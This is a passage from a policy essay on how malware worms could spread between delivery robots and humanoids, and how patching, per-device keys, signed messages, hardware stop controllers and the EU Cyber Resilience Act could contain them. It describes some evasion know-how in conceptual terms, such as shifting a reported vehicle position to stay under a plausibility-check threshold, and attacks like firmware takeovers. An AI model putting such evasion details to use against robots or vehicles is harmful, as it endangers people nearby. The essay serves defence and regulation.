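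Cleaning infected robots without patching them achieves little unless it is very fast. *Preventing Malware Pandemics in Mobile Devices by Establishing Response-time Bounds* (2016) distinguishes models in which a treated device becomes immune from models in which it can be reinfected. With R = 4, if operators patch each robot as they clean it, the worm still reaches about 98% of the fleet but then dies out. If they only clean the robots, the outbreak settles with about 75% of the fleet compromised at any moment.

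An attacker who blocks updates can keep robots compromised for longer. If they stay compromised for 80 days instead of 8, R rises to 40, and operators have to patch more than 97.5% of the fleet to stop the spread. A patching law should therefore also require a way to restore a robot that can't install new firmware, such as a protected copy of the original software that the robot can start from.

### What the example leaves out

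The model treats every robot as equally likely to meet every other, although a worm that travels by Bluetooth can spread only between robots that are close together. In *The Opportunistic Transmission of Wireless Worms between Mobile Devices*, Rhodes and Nekovee (2008) found in simulations that equations of this simple type still worked for moving devices when the contact rate was based on how the devices actually moved. For robots, the invented contact rate of 0.5 would have to be replaced with one based on their routes, their radio range and the time they spend near each other.

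Robots that share a depot every night would have a very different infection rate from robots that pass each other on a pavement. *A model for infection on graphs* (2008) assumes that moving devices can infect each other only when they are close, and criticises earlier models of mobile networks for relying on non-rigorous averages.

The choice of which robots to patch also matters. *Spatial Firewalls* (2020) studies how malware spreads through large wireless networks in which some devices act as secured zones that it can't cross. In one comparison, the malware broke out when the defender chose these devices at random, but stayed contained when the choice took account of how many connections each device had. An operator with limited time should therefore start with the robots that meet the most others, probably those in the largest depot. The 75% threshold could be higher than necessary if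 the operator chooses the robots well, or too low if it chooses them badly.

TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that real spread depends on how owners configure their robots, whether they separate their networks and how varied the firmware is. It considers a robot-to-robot outbreak from UniPwn unlikely. This is reasonable for robots scattered among laboratories and homes, but less so for a hundred robots charging in one room, and no field data can settle the question.

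### Fleets that share one flaw

A mix of robot makes can slow a worm in the same way as patches. If four makes are equally common and the flaw affects only one of them, three-quarters of the robots that a compromised one meets are immune, and R falls from 4 to the threshold of 1. With a fifth equally common make, R would fall below 1.

Counting brands can be misleading, though. Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs look like different products, but AHA! traces all their firmware to one codebase with two main branches, one for the G1 and one for the Go2. Robots from rival makers may also contain the same communication unit. A city that wants variety has to ask what is inside the machines. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to keep a list of software components but lets them decide whether to show it to customers, so the city would have to ask for the list in its contract.

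A shared update system is an even greater risk. If an attacker could get an altered update onto robots through a weakness like the one NIST recorded in Unitree's firmware protection, the system meant to deliver security fixes could spread a worm.

Partial patching can leave enough vulnerable robots for an outbreak to continue. The Act will not oblige makers to patch most robots sold before 11 December 2027. If those robots make up 30% of the machines in the example city and are the only ones left unpatched, R is still 1.2. If two operators have equal fleets that mix freely, and one patches 95% of its robots and the other 40%, the average is 67.5% and R is 1.3. The worm then keeps spreading through the second fleet and endangering people on the streets that both fleets use. A city therefore needs to apply its patching condition to every operator.

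### Keys and signed messages

Some design rules would limit these attacks even when a flaw remains. The simplest is to give each machine its own key, instead of a shared key like those UniPwn exploited. An attacker who takes one robot apart then learns only how to get into that robot.

However, separate keys are only as safe as the server that manages them, as the G1's missing ownership check and the Shark vacuums' overly broad certificates showed. A rule requiring separate keys should therefore also require the server to check ownership and limit each key to one machine.

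Machines should also reject messages that lack a valid signature or have expired. Sabet (2026), in *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*, built this rule into a system for drones that coordinate directly by radio, and tested it with a combination of real flights and simulation. The drones also reject repeats of old messages, and they check every message before it can affect how they fly. These checks are meant to keep out strangers, but they can't stop a false message from a drone with a valid key.

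### Checks on what other machines report

A plausibility check tests whether a message could be true. A robot might compare the message with its own sensor readings, reports from other robots, or simple physics. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 cross-check caught most crude fabrications, but existing defences missed most of the subtler attacks that Zhang and colleagues developed in 2026.

According to the later paper, the older check can miss the attack because it raises an alarm only when the shared picture and a car's own view disagree over more than about 2.7 square metres of road. If an attacker shifts the reported position of a 4-metre car by one metre, the real and false outlines overlap so much that the disagreement stays below that limit. Other defences compare the whole map of shared data, where the attack changes less than 0.04% of the locations. Making the alarms more sensitive would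 also make ordinary measurement errors trigger them more often.

*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes a check in which the receiving car uses the radio signal to estimate the sender's distance, then compares it with the position claimed in the message. The car drops the report if the two differ too much, or if the claimed position is beyond radio range. The method can't check a forwarded report, because the receiver has no signal from the car that first sent it. It also tests only distance, so an attacker 50 metres to the north could claim to be 50 metres to the east.

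The researchers decided against lowering a sender's trust score after a failed check because noise in the distance estimates lowered the scores of honest senders. Their system ignores the suspect message. This is a good reason for the law not to prescribe a particular check. A regulator could instead require the maker to show that no single outside message can cause a dangerous manoeuvre unless the machine's own sensors support the message.

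### Brakes that the network can't reach

Laflamme warns that an attacker could disable the G1's collision detection. It is a basic design mistake to let a networked computer switch off protection that people nearby depend on. A safer robot would have a small separate controller between its main computer and its motors, with its own short-range sensor and no radio. This controller would cap the robot's speed near people, whatever the main computer commanded.

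Industrial plants have long used this approach. *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK®'s Mitigations* (Ruohonen, Kang and Ramadan, 2025) compares the Cyber Resilience Act with a widely used catalogue of attack methods and defences. For industrial control systems, the catalogue recommends separating safety functions from other systems and adding mechanical or physical layers of protection. It also recommends using watchdog timers, which can trigger a safe state if a computer stops responding, and allowing devices to contact only listed network addresses.

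The comparison found that the Act and the catalogue fit together well, so a maker could use these measures to help meet the Act's broad requirements. It did not measure how many attacks the measures stop. The main argument for a separate controller is that it removes a path from the network to the brakes. The controller has to be part of the original design, because an over-the-air update can't add a circuit. It wouldn't prevent an attacker from parking a fleet on pedestrian crossings.

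A local stop switch lets people halt a robot that nobody can reach through the network. When the Darknavy researcher took over a Unitree humanoid, it no longer responded to its controller, so a stop command sent by the same route would have failed. A switch that cuts power to the motors would not depend on that route, although few people would want to get close enough to press it while the humanoid was swinging its fists. Cutting the power is fine for a six-wheeled delivery robot on level ground, but a 41-kilogram humanoid could fall on someone, so its switch should make it sit down first if it still can. Pressing the switch should also alert the operator, because some people would press it as a prank.

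### Limits on what one machine may tell another to do

Cooperating machines need to send each other some requests. For example, two delivery robots that meet on a narrow pavement have to settle which one gives way. But one robot doesn't need to switch off another's camera, send it into the road or install software on it, so makers can leave those commands out of the language the robots share.

In rough outline, Sabet's system lets a drone propose that another yield or wait its turn, and commit to a manoeuvre itself, but each commitment expires quickly. If no reply comes, the drone falls back on its own estimate of where its neighbours are. On-board collision avoidance remains as a last resort. The drones rely more on these fallbacks as the airspace gets more crowded or radio conditions worsen, so the limits make the system somewhat less efficient.

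An attacker with a valid key could still abuse the permitted requests, for example by asking every passing robot to yield. A cap on repeated requests would reduce the damage. The traffic-signal attack described earlier shows how much trouble a single sender can cause without such a cap.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's clause on other devices

The Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, has one requirement specifically about harm to other machines. Where relevant, a product must minimise the negative impact that it or connected devices have on "the availability of services provided by other devices or networks".

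This duty clearly covers a hijacked robot that floods a network with traffic until other devices can't use it. It arguably also covers a worm that shuts other robots down, if their deliveries count as a service. A maker could partly comply by limiting how many new connections a robot opens each minute, which would also slow a worm.

The clause does not naturally cover physical harm, though a robot that pushes another into the road, or into a pedestrian, does something much worse than make a service unavailable. The authorities can act against products that comply but are still dangerous. This power is useful after someone has noticed the danger, but it gives designers little guidance beforehand.

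The clause plausibly applies when false messages bring 200 robots to a halt, because the service has stopped. It probably doesn't apply if the messages send those robots down the wrong street, since the service is then unreliable but still available. The Act's separate rule on integrity protects data and commands against changes "not authorised by the user". That wording helps little when the attacker owns the sending robot, because the attacker is then the user.

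The best legal basis for plausibility checks is therefore the Act's general duty to provide security appropriate to the risks. The Act's introductory recitals support a broad reading of this duty, since they cover threats that pass through several products before reaching their target. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and a maker could reasonably dispute how much checking the duty requires. Driverless cars are outside the Act and depend on UN Regulation 155, which has similar weaknesses on false messages.

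A technical standard may make the clause more precise. *Annexes for the CRA standardisation request* lists a separate European standard on harm to the availability of other devices' services. Standards on related requirements, such as the integrity of commands, are due by 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act's main duties begin. The availability standard could limit connections and scanning, but its drafters can't easily turn a rule about availability into one about collisions. Lawmakers could cover collisions by extending the clause to the safety and integrity of other machines.

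### When the machines have different operators

Suppose a parcel company's robot starts attacking a grocer's robots, which come from a different maker. The parcel robot's maker has to fix the flaw and, within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, send the early warning that the European Commission requires. It also has to inform the affected users of its own product. The Act does not clearly oblige it to warn the grocer, who uses another maker's robots.

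If the grocer's robots have a flaw of their own, such as accepting unsigned commands, their maker must act. If they only acted on a false message with a valid signature, the maker could argue that they worked as designed. Authorities can order makers, importers and distributors to correct, withdraw or recall a product. These powers don't cover a company that only runs robots, so the Act gives authorities no direct way to make the parcel company park its fleet that evening.

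The parcel company can stop its robot sooner than anyone else, so it should have to stop it as soon as it has good reason to think the robot is attacking others, even if the flaw is the maker's fault. The companies can argue about the cost later. For this to work, each robot needs a visible identification number, and each operator needs a contact who answers at any hour. Many American states already require the number on delivery robots. The grocer should be free to block messages from the parcel robot and stop its own machines, but not to break into the parcel company's system in return.

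A duty to stop on request would let attackers shut down an uncompromised fleet with false complaints. The operator could first disconnect the suspect robot from other machines and slow it down while checking its logs. It could then park the robot if the complaint proves right, or at any point if someone is in danger. Disconnecting the robot must not cut off the operator's own stop command. A city could write these steps into its permits. It would also need staff who can use the local stop on every model it allows, in case the operator doesn't answer.
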